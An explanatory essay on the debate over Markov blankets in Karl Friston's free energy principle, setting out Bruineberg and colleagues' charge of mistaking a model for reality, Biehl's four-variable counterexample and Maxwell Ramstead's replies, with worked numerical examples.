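# Maxwell Ramstead's defense of Markov blankets against the map-territory fallacy charge

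## What a Markov blanket is and what the free energy principle says about it

The free energy principle is a mathematical framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have been developing since the mid-2000s. It describes anything that persists, whether a cell, a person or a social group, as if it were inferring the causes of whatever impinges on it. This description requires a boundary between the thing and its surroundings, which Friston defines using a statistical construct called a Markov blanket. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, allege that Friston and his followers have mistaken a tool for analysing models for a real boundary between organisms and the world. Maxwell Ramstead, a frequent co-author of Friston's, replied in two papers. In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) answered that the principle is physics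 rather than metaphysics, and that one can hold it while regarding all scientific models as useful fictions. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, went further and argued that the accusation is itself a fallacy.

Bruineberg and colleagues, most of them philosophers, posted a preprint of their article on 1 December 2020. The rewritten version, *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, appeared online on 22 October 2021 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that publishes long "target articles" together with short commentaries by other researchers. Ramstead posted his commentary, about a thousand words long, in December 2021. The 2022 issue carried 35 commentaries, including Ramstead's, and the four authors' response, "The Emperor Is Naked". In August 2022 Ramstead and colleagues posted the longer reply, which they revised in June 2025.

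### Conditional independence and the blanket of a node

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as part of a method for reasoning under uncertainty. The idea behind them is conditional independence. Two variables x₁ and x₂ are conditionally independent given a third, x₃, when

p(x₁, x₂ | x₃) = p(x₁ | x₃) p(x₂ | x₃)

In words, someone who already knows x₃ learns nothing more about x₁ by finding out x₂.

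A Bayesian network displays such relations as a diagram. Each variable is a node, arrows run from a variable to those that depend on it directly, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. Bruineberg and colleagues adapt Pearl's example of a house alarm. The alarm responds to movement, which could come from a burglar or the neighbour's cat, but a power surge can also set it off. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone the owner if they hear it. John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

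```
burglar  → movement   ← cat
movement → alarm      ← power surge
alarm    → Gloria calls
alarm    → John calls ← tinnitus
```

A call from Gloria makes a call from John more likely, so the two are dependent. But once the owner knows whether the alarm went off, Gloria's call provides no further information about whether John will call.

The Markov blanket of a node is the set of nodes that shields it from the rest of the network. In a Bayesian network, it consists of the node's parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables its arrows point to) and the children's other parents. The blanket of John's call is the alarm and the tinnitus, and that of movement is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge.

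The power surge belongs in that list even though surges and movements have nothing to do with each other. If the alarm has gone off, learning that there was no surge makes it more likely that something moved, because it rules out one of the two possible explanations. Anyone estimating whether something moved therefore needs to know about the surge as well as the other three values, but needs nothing else.

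Pearl originally called any shielding set a Markov blanket and used "Markov boundary" for the smallest one. Many later authors, including Bruineberg and colleagues, use "Markov blanket" for the smallest set.

Markov blankets are useful in practice because they reduce the computation needed to estimate a variable. In their 2020 preprint, Bruineberg and colleagues work through an example network with eighteen hidden variables. A standard approximate method would estimate one of them by averaging over the other seventeen, but the variable they pick has only six variables in its blanket, and averaging over those six is enough.

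### From networks to things

Friston began applying Markov blankets to systems that change over time around 2012, and much of the later work followed the approach in his paper "Life as we know it" (2013). The procedure starts with a choice of internal states, µ. Their Markov blanket is b, and all remaining states are external states, η. The blanket states that external states act on directly are called sensory states. The rest are called active states, and they typically act on external states.

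In a bacterium, for example, the internal states would be its internal chemistry, the sensory states the receptors on its surface, the active states the motion of its flagella, and the external states the surrounding fluid. Influence runs in a loop from fluid to receptors to chemistry to flagella and back to the fluid. The blanket rules out direct influence between inside and outside, but it does not seal the system off. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* describes open systems that exchange matter, energy or information with their surroundings.

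Ramstead and colleagues call any thing a "particle", meaning its internal states together with its blanket. In their view, a thing must have this partition to exist at all, because if nobody could tell its states apart from everything else, it would not be a thing.

A loop cannot be a Bayesian network as it stands, because the arrows lead back to their start. The variables need time labels, and then there are two ways to state the independence. One concerns a system that has settled into a stable long-run distribution of states: at any single moment, the internal and external states are independent given the state of the blanket at that moment. That is a steady-state blanket. The other concerns whole histories, and gives a path blanket. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) takes the second route. There the condition is

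P(η, µ | b) = P(η | b) P(µ | b)

with each letter standing for an entire path through time. Someone with a complete record of events at the boundary would learn nothing more about the inside from a complete record of the outside.

### Surprisal

Ramstead and colleagues summarise the free energy principle as a principle of least surprisal. The surprisal of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, so rare states have high surprisal. Using natural logarithms, a state with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and a state with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. A state's probability depends on the kind of thing that is in it. Fish are nearly always in water, so a fish on the riverbank is in a high-surprisal state, and if it stays there it will soon cease to exist as a fish.

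Read this way, the principle starts from the near-tautology that things that last are mostly in their characteristic states. Its proponents accept this and say they are formalising the truism that "systems will do what it is that they do on average". The step from this truism to inference is more surprising.

### Inference by approximation

That step borrows a technique from statistics. Suppose a shopper knocks on a watermelon, hears a sound y and wants to know the hidden state x, ripe or unripe. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

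p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each hidden state given the observation. Computing the denominator, p(y), requires summing over every hidden state that could have produced the sound. This is easy for the watermelon, but usually infeasible for a problem with many interacting hidden variables.

Variational inference avoids the sum. The statistician keeps the generative model, the joint distribution p(x, y) over causes and observations, and picks a second, simpler distribution q(x), the recognition model. The statistician then adjusts q to make it as close as possible to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise.

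In the free energy principle, external states replace the hidden causes, and the particle's own states replace the observations. The generative model becomes p(η, b, µ), a joint distribution over external, blanket and internal states. The central claim is that the internal states encode the recognition model q(η), a distribution over external states.

For any given state of the blanket, the internal states have an average, and so do the external states. Ramstead and colleagues cite a mathematical result that, wherever there is a Markov blanket, a function σ maps the average internal state to the average external state. The average internal state therefore encodes a distribution over external states by fixing its centre. As a rough analogy, the height of a column of mercury varies with the temperature of the room, so anyone who knows the scale can treat the height as an estimate of the temperature.

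The term used in the literature here is "beliefs", though Ramstead and colleagues grant that "estimator" might be better. They present the inference as an "as if" description, which does not require the particle to calculate anything.

### The formula, with numbers

Variational free energy compares the recognition model with the generative model:

free energy = E_q[log q(η)] − E_q[log p(η, b, µ)]

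= KL[q(η) ‖ p(η | b, µ)] − log p(b, µ)

E_q stands for an average weighted by q. The second line follows from the first because the joint probability p(η, b, µ) is the product of p(η | b, µ) and p(b, µ), and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The term log p(b, µ) does not depend on η, so averaging does not change it.

The last term, −log p(b, µ), is the surprisal of the particle's own states. The divergence measures how far the recognition model is from the true posterior. It is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprisal. Ramstead and colleagues use F for the divergence alone, while Bruineberg and colleagues use it for the whole free energy. Because of the blanket, µ adds no information about η once b is known, so the posterior p(η | b, µ) equals p(η | b).

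Take a case with only two external states, food nearby and no food nearby. Let the internal states encode q = (0.8, 0.2), an estimate of 80 per cent for food. Let the true posterior be (0.9, 0.1), and let the particle's current blanket and internal states have probability p(b, µ) = 0.25. Then

divergence = 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044 nats

surprisal = −log 0.25 ≈ 1.386 nats

free energy ≈ 1.431 nats

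(The rounded figures add up to 1.430; the unrounded ones give 1.431.)

The first line of the formula gives the same result without the posterior. The joint probabilities are 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for food and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for no food. The average of log q is −0.500 and the average log of the joint probabilities is −1.931, so the difference is again 1.431. Free energy is useful in statistics because a statistician can lower it using only q and the generative model, without working out the posterior or the surprisal.

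The particle can lower its free energy in two ways. If its internal states change so that q becomes (0.9, 0.1), the divergence falls to zero and free energy falls to 1.386, which is the surprisal. In active inference, the theory of brains and behaviour that Friston and others derive from the principle, perception is this kind of adjustment. The particle can also act to change what reaches its senses. If it moves into a state of probability 0.5 while q and the posterior stay the same, surprisal falls to 0.693 and free energy to 0.738.

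### Maps, territories and attitudes to models

Philosophers often compare a scientific model to a map and the thing it represents to the territory. The two have different properties. For example, Bruineberg and colleagues note in their preprint that a model of the sun is not hot. Some marks on a map stand for features of the land, such as rivers and mountains, but contour lines do not correspond to actual lines on the ground. To reify a model is to treat one of its features as a feature of the thing modelled, without justification. Critics accuse Friston's school of doing this with Markov blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed boundary in the world a "Friston blanket".

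The map-territory metaphor needs care in this field because there may be two maps. For example, a neuroscientist might combine brain recordings with eye-tracking to work out how a person models a visual scene. The neuroscientist has one model on the computer and attributes another to the person's brain. Both models are distinct from the scene itself.

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish three views of how much a model commits its user to. An instrumentalist takes a model to be only a useful tool. Ramstead describes this as the view that all scientific models are literally false but help people understand the world. A realist holds that a good model captures something real, perhaps through idealisation, so a Markov blanket in the model can represent a boundary in nature. A literalist holds that the mathematical parts of the model exist in the world as stated, and that the world just is a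 network of interacting systems, each of which is itself a finer network. Colombo (2022) works with the same three positions in *Nothing but a useful tool?*, one of the 35 commentaries. Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff stress the difference between realism and literalism. In their view, a realist about these models need not suppose that an organism literally embodies the mathematics.

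## The charge that a modelling tool was mistaken for a real boundary

Bruineberg and colleagues have no objection to Markov blankets in statistics. Their complaint is that Friston's school borrows the good reputation that blankets earned there to support claims about organisms. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A Pearl blanket is a property of a model.
2. Much of the literature on the free energy principle uses blankets as physical boundaries of cells, organisms and minds.
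3. Getting from the model to the physical boundary takes extra assumptions, some technical and some philosophical, which authors in the field rarely state.
4. So the scientific standing of Pearl blankets does not pass automatically to Friston blankets.

Extra assumptions are necessary because conditional independence holds relative to a set of variables that a researcher has to choose. Statisticians often choose between models by Bayesian model selection, which favours the model that best balances fit against complexity for a particular set of data. A researcher who records only behaviour may therefore end up with a different model, and different blankets, from one who also records brain activity. A realist who wants the blanket to reveal an organism's boundary must justify starting from one model rather than another. Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that the blanket adds much once that choice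 has been justified.

Some realists reply that only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy mark the boundaries of living or cognitive things. But too many systems qualify. Researchers have given free-energy descriptions of the Earth's climate, of enzyme reactions and of the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine.

This leaves proponents with a dilemma. They can keep to Pearl blankets, which are innocuous but have so far settled nothing of philosophical interest about life or the mind. Or they can treat blankets as real boundaries, which would be interesting, but the interest may then come entirely from the added metaphysics, which nobody has yet argued for. This conclusion applies only to people who read the claims about boundaries as a realist would, and not to those who, like Ramstead in his commentary, regard all scientific models as useful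 fictions.

Bruineberg and colleagues match the two options to two research programmes. In "inference with a model", an organism uses a model of its surroundings to work out what is causing its sensations, and blankets only simplify the calculation. In "inference within a model", a scientist represents the organism and its surroundings as one network and looks for the organism's boundary in that network. Only the second programme could show where an organism ends. Bruineberg and colleagues consider it legitimate and compare it to work on Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation that researchers use to explore ideas about self-maintenance without claiming to depict real organisms. They object when people present the results as discoveries about actual boundaries.

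### The primordial soup

Their main example is a simulation from Friston's 2013 paper "Life as we know it", in which a "primordial soup" of particles moves through a viscous fluid. The particles affect one another at short range through Newtonian and electrochemical forces, but Friston prevented a third of them from exerting any electrochemical force on the others. The particles end up forming something like a blob.

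The blanket comes from an analysis of the blob:

1. Friston draws up a matrix that records which particles affect which others electrochemically at the end of the run.
2. A technique from network analysis picks out the eight most densely coupled particles, and Friston stipulates that these are the internal states.
3. Friston reads their blanket off the matrix and sorts all the other particles into sensory, active and external states in the usual way.

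In a picture of the soup coloured by these labels, the blanket particles surround the internal ones much as a membrane surrounds a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising because the forces are short-range and the particles are crowded together, so particles that are close in the matrix will mostly be close in space. They also point to choices that shaped the result. The matrix leaves out the simulation's Newtonian forces, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a very different matrix. The procedure also assumes that the soup had reached its steady state when the run stopped, but the original paper doesn't make clear whether it had.

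Labelling simulated particles is still only interpreting a simulation. The authors' more serious objection is that Friston then described the physical system itself as something that "possesses" a Markov blanket.

Friston and his co-authors have since conceded much of the point about choices. In a 2021 paper they wrote that "there is no pretense that there is any unique particular partition", because starting from different internal states gives a different blanket. This concession does not obviously hurt a realist. Sprevak (2022), in *What realism about agents requires*, argues that a realist should expect many boundaries, since cells, people and nations can all count as agents and sit inside one another. Before asking where an agent ends, one has to specify the kind of agent, and the choice of forces and thresholds does this. Sprevak compares a blanket to an average. A person's mean coffee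 consumption depends on a scheme for turning coffee into numbers, yet nobody thinks it is confused to ascribe the mean to the person.

This seems right, because a result isn't unreal just because a modeller had to make a choice. But Sprevak agrees that proponents should be more explicit about their assumptions. His defence also fits the soup rather badly, because Bruineberg and colleagues could find no clear reason for choosing eight particles in particular.

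### The doctor's hammer

The knee-jerk example is meant to show that a Markov blanket can be in the wrong place even when everyone agrees on the network. A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap and the leg kicks. The leg could also move because the patient chose to move it or because a third person kicked it.

```
doctor's intention  → hammer strike → spinal neurons
patient's intention → motor command → spinal neurons
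spinal neurons      → leg movement  ← third person's kick
```

If the patient's motor command is the internal state, its parent is the patient's intention and its child is the activity of the spinal neurons. The spinal neurons have another parent, the hammer strike, so the hammer lies on the blanket of the motor command, just as the power surge lay on the blanket of movement in the alarm network. Friston's rule makes the hammer a sensory state of the patient because the doctor's intention, which is external, acts on it. But a hammer in a doctor's hand isn't part of the patient's sensory surface. Choosing the spinal neurons as the internal state instead doesn't help, because the third person's kick is then an active state on the blanket, alongside the patient's own movement.

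In *Good theoretical debate, but insufficient proof of concept* (2022), Rainer Spiegel, a hospital physician in Basel, objects to the physiology of the knee-jerk example. Spiegel points out that the reflex passes through a single synapse in the spinal cord, and that intentions and commands from the brain are not part of it. Spiegel removes them, along with the third person's kick, which leaves the doctor's intention as an external state, the hammer as sensory, the spinal neurons as internal and the movement as active. Spiegel sees nothing counterintuitive in that.

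Spiegel is right about the reflex, and the article also mistakenly calls the neurons "cortical" at one point, though the caption places them in the spine. But Spiegel's correction leaves the hammer on the blanket, because the hammer is a parent of the spinal neurons in the corrected network. Spiegel also shares the article's wider doubts, and expects counterintuitive boundaries to return once the model includes the muscle and the hormonal and electrolyte disorders that alter reflexes.

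A more detailed model is a better solution. The hammer stretches a muscle, which then sends a signal to the neurons. If the modeller adds this signal as a node between the hammer and the neurons, it replaces the hammer on the blanket, as we would intuitively expect. Bruineberg and colleagues anticipate this move and reply that there is no natural point at which to stop adding nodes. They quote the philosopher Michael Anderson's observation that there is always a cause closer to the brain than the one at the retina or fingertip, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. So the misplaced hammer is an artefact of a coarse model, and the example better supports the more general complaint that a blanket's location depends on how finely the modeller divides the causal chain.

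### Did anyone commit the fallacy in print?

Bruineberg and colleagues quote passages as evidence that people confuse the model with the world. Their clearest example is a 2018 paper by Friston and the neuroscientist Micah Allen. On one page, Allen and Friston write that the boundary between internal and external states "can be described as a Markov blanket". An instrumentalist could accept that, since it claims only that a blanket is a usable description. On the next page, they write that a system's existence "depends upon conserving its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". Here the blanket is something a system must keep intact or else dissolve into its environment, as a cell would if it lost its membrane.

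Bruineberg and colleagues find the same slide from modelling tool to real boundary elsewhere. Several papers describe blankets as "inducing" conditional independence or "rendering" states independent, as though the blanket were a cause of the pattern rather than a name for it. In a 2018 paper, Ramstead and two co-authors suggested that one could think of the surface of a cell, or a carefully chosen set of nodes on the World Wide Web, as a blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues add in a note that they accuse people of assuming a direct and non-arbitrary match between a blanket in a model and a meaningful boundary in the world, not of believing that the world is made of Bayesian graphs.

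Loose wording is weak evidence of confused thinking, and the passage from Allen and Friston appears in a discussion of living cells, whose boundary really is a membrane. But Allen (2022), in *The seductive allure of cargo cult computationalism*, calls the critics' arguments compelling and lists some of his own papers among the field's bad examples.

In *Making reification concrete* (2022), the philosopher of science Mel Andrews makes a more basic objection, that the article charges people with reification without defining it. Andrews defines reification as a "mis-mapping of formal structure onto target phenomena", or onto our theories of them, that leads us to misunderstand the causal structure of nature. Talking about the world as if it had mathematical properties is not enough to meet this definition. Scientists do that all the time, and Andrews compares them to children who pretend that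 sand is lava while knowing that it is sand. Andrews reads most of the disputed passages as steps in building a model, not as claims of fact. Andrews adds that if loose talk were enough, the critics would be guilty too, because they write of the "scientific credibility" of Pearl blankets, which are a piece of mathematics that no observation can confirm.

The critics answered the suggestion that they had misread the literature by quoting Friston's commentary, in which he asks whether the free energy principle uses Markov blankets in an ontological sense and answers "Yes". That is a good answer to the claim that nobody meant these statements as claims about the world. But it doesn't meet Andrews's definition, which also requires that the claims be mistaken about causes. The talk of blankets "inducing" independence comes closest to meeting that definition, if its authors meant it literally.

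### One kind of blanket or two?

Ramstead rejects the distinction between Pearl blankets and Friston blankets, on which the charge rests. He argues that both "just are" Markov blankets, since both express conditional independence. Pearl blankets arise in static inference on a Bayesian network and Friston blankets arise among quantities that change over time, but this difference in mathematical setting does not make them different objects.

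He illustrates this with the sequence formed by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1. Among the natural numbers, there is nothing between consecutive members of the sequence or below 0, whereas among the real numbers there are infinitely many numbers in both places. The number 1 is the same object in both settings, though its properties differ.

The analogy supports Ramstead's claim about identity, but it also helps his critics. If properties change with the setting, then a result that holds in one setting needs a new proof in the other. For example, a proof that no natural number lies between 1 and 2 does not carry over to the reals. The critics concluded that the standing of blankets in statistics does not transfer automatically to blankets in physics, and one can accept this while agreeing that the definition is the same. The analogy also does not bear on physical boundaries, because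 both of its settings are mathematical.

In *The Emperor Is Naked*, their response to the commentaries, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) took up three questions. The first was "Are Friston blankets just Pearl blankets?", and they answered with "a resounding no". They wrote that a Pearl blanket is just a statement about conditional independence, while a Friston blanket also requires a particular pattern of coupling that restricts which variables may directly influence which others. They added that conditional independence can be extended to systems that change over time in several ways, so Friston's is not the only natural one. Their evidence for the coupling requirement comes from an exchange that had begun two years earlier.

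### A counterexample with four variables

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, noticed that Friston had used two definitions of a Markov blanket. In 2013 he defined it by coupling, requiring that external states not directly influence active or internal states, and that internal states not directly influence sensory or external states. Later papers defined it by conditional independence in the system's steady-state, or long-run, distribution. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other.

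Their counterexample has one variable of each kind: external η, sensory s, active a and internal µ. Each changes at a rate that depends on the current values, plus random noise:

```
rate of η = −η − ⅔s − ⅔a
rate of s = −⅔η − s − ⅔a
rate of a = −⅔s − a − ⅔µ
rate of µ = −⅔s − ⅔a − µ
```

The internal variable µ does not appear in the equations for η and s, and the external variable η does not appear in those for a and µ, so the coupling condition holds. The long-run distribution is Gaussian, which means that two variables are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in the inverse covariance matrix is zero. The entry for η and µ is −12/85, or about −0.14, so they still have a correlation of about 0.15 given s and a.

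The leftover correlation comes from the system's past. Earlier values of s and a influenced both η and µ, and the present values do not fully reveal what the earlier ones were. So µ still holds some information about η that the blanket's current state lacks. Whether the arrows alone guarantee a blanket depends on the mathematical setting. They do in a Bayesian network without loops, where a modeller can read the blanket off them, but not in a system with feedback.

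Within the family of systems that Biehl and colleagues considered, independence holds only at isolated settings of the coupling strengths. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, report a similar result for most of the linear systems they studied. Conversely, the long-run distribution of another four-variable system satisfies the independence condition even though there are weak direct links, with a strength of about −0.08, between inside and outside.

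Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accepted that neither condition implies the other. They argued that the principle "only applies to Markov blankets that emerge under sparse flows", so both conditions must hold. They conceded that early papers had not made this explicit and called much of the criticism "completely understandable in light of this omission".

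They also described a class of systems in which both conditions hold. A system's average motion has two parts. One moves towards more probable states, which have lower surprisal. The other, called solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states, as a marble might circle the inside of a bowl without sinking. Friston and colleagues require, among other things, that no solenoidal flow couple external or sensory states to active or internal ones. The counterexample has such flow between η and a and between s and µ, so the requirement rules it out.

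The labels "sensory" and "active" can fit poorly under restrictions of this kind. Biehl and colleagues showed that, under a stricter version, influence can pass only along a chain from external to sensory to active to internal states and back, so sensory states never act directly on internal ones. They question whether such states should be called sensory. Friston and colleagues accept the chain as a special case, perhaps a common one where forces are short-range, but their general form allows sensory states to influence internal states directly.

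A theory can have a limited domain, so the counterexample does not refute the principle in its restricted form. It does refute the idea that a physical boundary guarantees a Markov blanket. A cell membrane may stop the inside and outside from touching, yet the statistical independence that a blanket requires could still fail. Bruineberg and colleagues are therefore right that Friston's use of blankets needs assumptions that Pearl's does not, but they go too far in calling the coupling requirement arbitrary. It was Friston's definition in 2013, and it reasonably expresses the idea that inside and outside interact only through a boundary. The restriction on solenoidal flow is harder to justify in that way, since its role is to make the two conditions hold at the same time.

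Ramstead's claim that there is only one kind of blanket holds in a narrow sense, because the independence condition is the same in both settings. The exchange does not settle how many real systems satisfy that condition. Friston and others conjectured that large systems with sparse coupling nearly always do, and Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, reports a proof for the limit of very many dimensions. The proof uses a weaker, "soft" blanket that does not completely isolate the inside.

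## Ramstead's two arguments that the charge is itself a fallacy

*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* appears to exist only as a preprint. In the June 2025 version, Ramstead and colleagues answer both Bruineberg and colleagues and the philosopher Thomas van Es.

Scientists use models to understand organisms, but writers in the free energy literature also say that organisms use models to get around in the world. In *Living models or life modelled?*, Van Es (2020) objected that these writers apply findings about the scientist's model directly to the organism without arguing that the organism uses it. *Tools for Thought* (Van Es 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the article, labels the resulting position "model-instrumentalism, covariation-realism", meaning that an organism's inner states really do vary with its surroundings, but the model belongs to the scientist.

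Ramstead and colleagues mostly answer van Es's version of the charge. According to them, their critics call it reification to claim that things engage in inference. Bruineberg and colleagues were more concerned that a blanket in a model need not mark a boundary in the world.

### A model of a modeller

The first argument is that the theory involves two models, one belonging to the scientist and the other to the particle:

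1. A scientist writes down a generative model, p(η, b, µ), which covers the whole system.
2. If this model contains a Markov blanket, the function σ lets the internal states encode a recognition model, q(η).
3. Anything that estimates a statistic of something else represents that thing.
4. So the particle represents its surroundings, and the scientist's model describes it doing so. The two models are different mathematical objects, and the theory does not confuse them.

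On this account, the free energy principle is a map of whatever in the territory "behaves as if it were a map". Ramstead and colleagues call this position "nested representationalism" because the scientist's representation is about another representation.

Step 3 uses "represents" in a very weak sense. Ramstead and colleagues say that anything coupled to another thing has a model of it in a "very trivial sense", because its states carry information about the other thing's states. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Towards a Geometry and Analysis for Bayesian Mechanics*, gives the example of a stone in the sun. The stone's temperature tracks the temperature around it, so by this definition the stone models its environment. It may have only one internal variable for this, whereas a human brain has millions.

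The two distributions are distinct. In the earlier example, p assigns probabilities to combinations of food, blanket states and internal states, while q is just the pair (0.8, 0.2). But Bruineberg and colleagues had already accepted that a scientist can model something that has its own model, as long as nobody confuses the two models. The argument also doesn't answer their complaint about boundaries, because step 2 introduces the blanket as a feature of the scientist's model. Ramstead and colleagues' premise that a thing must be separable from its surroundings supports the claim that some boundary exists, but not the claim that a particular blanket in a particular model correctly marks it.

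Ramstead and colleagues' argument against van Es depends on what "model" means. Van Es accepts that the inside and outside of an organism vary together, but doubts that this amounts to the organism having a model. Ramstead and colleagues define "model" so that varying together in the right way is enough. They are free to use that definition, but a stone also meets it, so it can't support the stronger claim that an organism uses a model to guide what it does.

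### Which one is the map?

Ramstead and colleagues are less careful about the two levels than their argument requires. In one passage, they call the generative model the "territory" that characterises the system, but a little later they identify the same distribution as "our map (as scientists and modellers)". They eventually explain that calling the system itself a generative model is shorthand for saying that the scientist's model is supposed to capture all the dependencies in the system.

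This explanation removes the contradiction. But readers who took such sentences literally had some excuse, since the shorthand uses one name for both the model and the thing modelled.

In a later paper, *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024) clarify this by assigning the generative model to the scientist and treating the full system as the territory. They stress that a particle's internal states encode only the recognition model. To say that the brain encodes the generative model, they write, would arguably "constitute a map-territory fallacy". They acknowledge that people often say this in the free energy literature, and attribute it to an older machine learning approach called the Helmholtz machine. This is a neural network whose connections do encode both models. So they defend the mathematics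 but accept that a common way of describing it would be a mistake if meant literally.

The word "map" also changes meaning. In mathematics, a map is a function that takes each member of one set to a member of another, and σ is a map in this sense. Ramstead and colleagues point out that such a function needs separate internal and external states to connect. They conclude that without a Markov blanket there can be "no map, and therefore, no fallacy".

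But their critics use "map" to mean a representation, such as a diagram or a set of equations. A hiker who expects contour lines painted on a hillside has confused map and territory, whether or not the hill has a Markov blanket. The conclusion follows only if "map" means the function σ, and then it is not about the mistake the critics described.

### Free energy with its sign reversed

The second argument links free energy to a well-established method in statistics. The entropy of a distribution is its average surprisal, −E_q[log q], and it is highest when every outcome is equally likely. In 1957, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the constrained maximum entropy principle, under which someone with limited information should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what they know.

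Suppose a gambler knows only that a die's long-run average is 4.5, where a fair die averages 3.5. Under the principle, the probabilities rise smoothly from about 5 per cent for a one to about 35 per cent for a six. Any other distribution with that average would include information that the gambler doesn't have. Ramstead and colleagues call a model "Jaynes optimal" if it respects the known constraints without overfitting them.

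Reversing the sign of free energy gives an entropy minus a penalty:

−free energy = −E_q[log q] − E_q[−log p(η, b, µ)]

In the food example, the entropy of q = (0.8, 0.2) is 0.500 nats and the penalty is 1.931, so the total is −1.431. Free energy is the negative of this total, 1.431, so raising the total lowers free energy. If q moves to the true posterior, (0.9, 0.1), the entropy falls to 0.325, but the penalty falls by more, to 1.711, so the total rises to −1.386.

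Sakthivadivel calls this relationship "a bit trivial", since it consists of changing a sign and then maximising instead of minimising. Ramstead and colleagues want something stronger. They split the penalty into two parts:

J(η) = −log p(η | b, µ)

C = −log p(b, µ)

J is the surprisal of an external state given the particle's states, and C is the surprisal of the particle's own states. They say that minimising free energy is equivalent to maximising the entropy of q subject to J being, on average, no greater than C.

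As stated, this is wrong. Reversing the sign of free energy gives −C, but the constrained problem has +C. This small slip is harmless by itself, since C does not depend on q. Using C as a limit on the average of J is a bigger problem. In the food example, J is 0.105 for food and 2.303 for no food, and C is 1.386. An estimate of 50 per cent for each gives an average J of 1.204, which is within the limit. An even split has the highest entropy of any distribution over two states, so the constrained maximum is (0.5, 0.5), not the posterior (0.9, 0.1), and a particle that followed this rule would ignore its sensory evidence about food.

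Sakthivadivel's version requires the average of J to equal C exactly. In this example, that gives an estimate of about 42 per cent for food, even further from the posterior.

This is because the two methods treat the penalty differently. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) explains that maximum entropy holds the average energy fixed as a constraint, whereas variational inference lets it change. In a constrained problem, the penalty has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and one normally solves for the weight that makes the constraint hold. The free energy formula instead fixes the weight at 1.

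There are two ways to restore the equivalence. One is to fix the weight at 1, but this gives the original free energy problem with its sign reversed. The other is to replace C with 0.325, the entropy of the posterior, but this requires knowing in advance how uncertain the posterior is. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) states the general result with the weights already at their solved values, and the result is correct in that form. Free energy and maximum entropy are closely related, but the constraint in Ramstead and colleagues' proof is not the one that connects them.

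### The particle from the outside

Sakthivadivel then argues that a Markov blanket is symmetrical, since it separates the inside from the outside just as much as the outside from the inside. One can therefore swap the internal and external states and ask what an observer in the environment should believe about the particle, rather than what the particle believes. In *Agent/Environment Symmetry and Entropy/Free Energy Duality (Bayesian Mechanics I)*, a plain-language account of the work, Sakthivadivel (2022) describes this swap as the second of two steps, after the change from free energy to entropy. Mathematicians call such a pairing of opposite perspectives a duality.

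The column of mercury from the earlier analogy shows how it works. The observer knows the average temperature of the room and the scale that relates temperature to height. Let k be the height that corresponds to that average. Ramstead and colleagues have the observer maximise

entropy of p(µ | b) − λ(E[(µ − k)²] − Σ)

where µ is the actual height, λ is the Lagrange multiplier and Σ is the variance of the temperature. The result is a bell curve centred on k. In other words, the observer expects the column to stand at about the height that matches the room. (The formula also gives the height the same variance as the temperature, which suits only a scale of one unit per degree.)

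Ramstead and colleagues say that the free energy and maximum entropy descriptions can be converted into each other. The first describes what a particle "believes" about its environment, and the second describes how the particle behaves from the environment's perspective. Since maximum entropy gives the best model available on a given state of knowledge, they conclude that the free energy model of a particle's beliefs is also an outside observer's optimal model of the system. They take this to answer Vicente Raja and co-authors, who argued in 2021 that the free energy principle is merely one formal approach among others. They also claim that the principle sets "absolute constraints" on what can count as a model of a physical process, and compare this to Kant's attempt to find the limits of reason from within reason.

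The theorem they cite for the duality has a gap, at least in the version Sakthivadivel posted in April 2022. The proof equates the average surprisal of the internal states with their average value, appealing to a property of the exponential distribution. But an exponential distribution with mean m has an average surprisal of 1 + log m, which equals m only when m is 1. The mercury example does not depend on this step, because the bell curve follows directly from the constraint.

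Sakthivadivel is also more modest about the scope of the result, which concerns distributions of states, not trajectories, and systems that one can treat as in equilibrium. Sakthivadivel remarks that this simplified version is most informative about "boring things", such as stones. It falls far short of a theory of the best possible model of a living organism.

### Optimal relative to what?

Even if the mathematics were correct, the conclusion would depend on what the modeller assumes. The observer in the mercury example assumes that the column's height corresponds to the room's temperature. This assumption is the constraint, so the resulting model describes a column that tracks the room's temperature. Ramstead and colleagues openly describe the procedure as maximising entropy under the constraint that "our model should model a system modelling its environment". Because the procedure assumes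 that the system models its environment, it can't also be evidence for that claim.

Ramstead and colleagues' argument also assumes that particles model their surroundings optimally, and they offer the complete class theorem in support. Roughly, the theorem is that a decision rule behaves like a Bayesian one if no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some. They write that the theorem shows that optimal agents "do exist", but it does not show that a given cell, stone or person is one of them.

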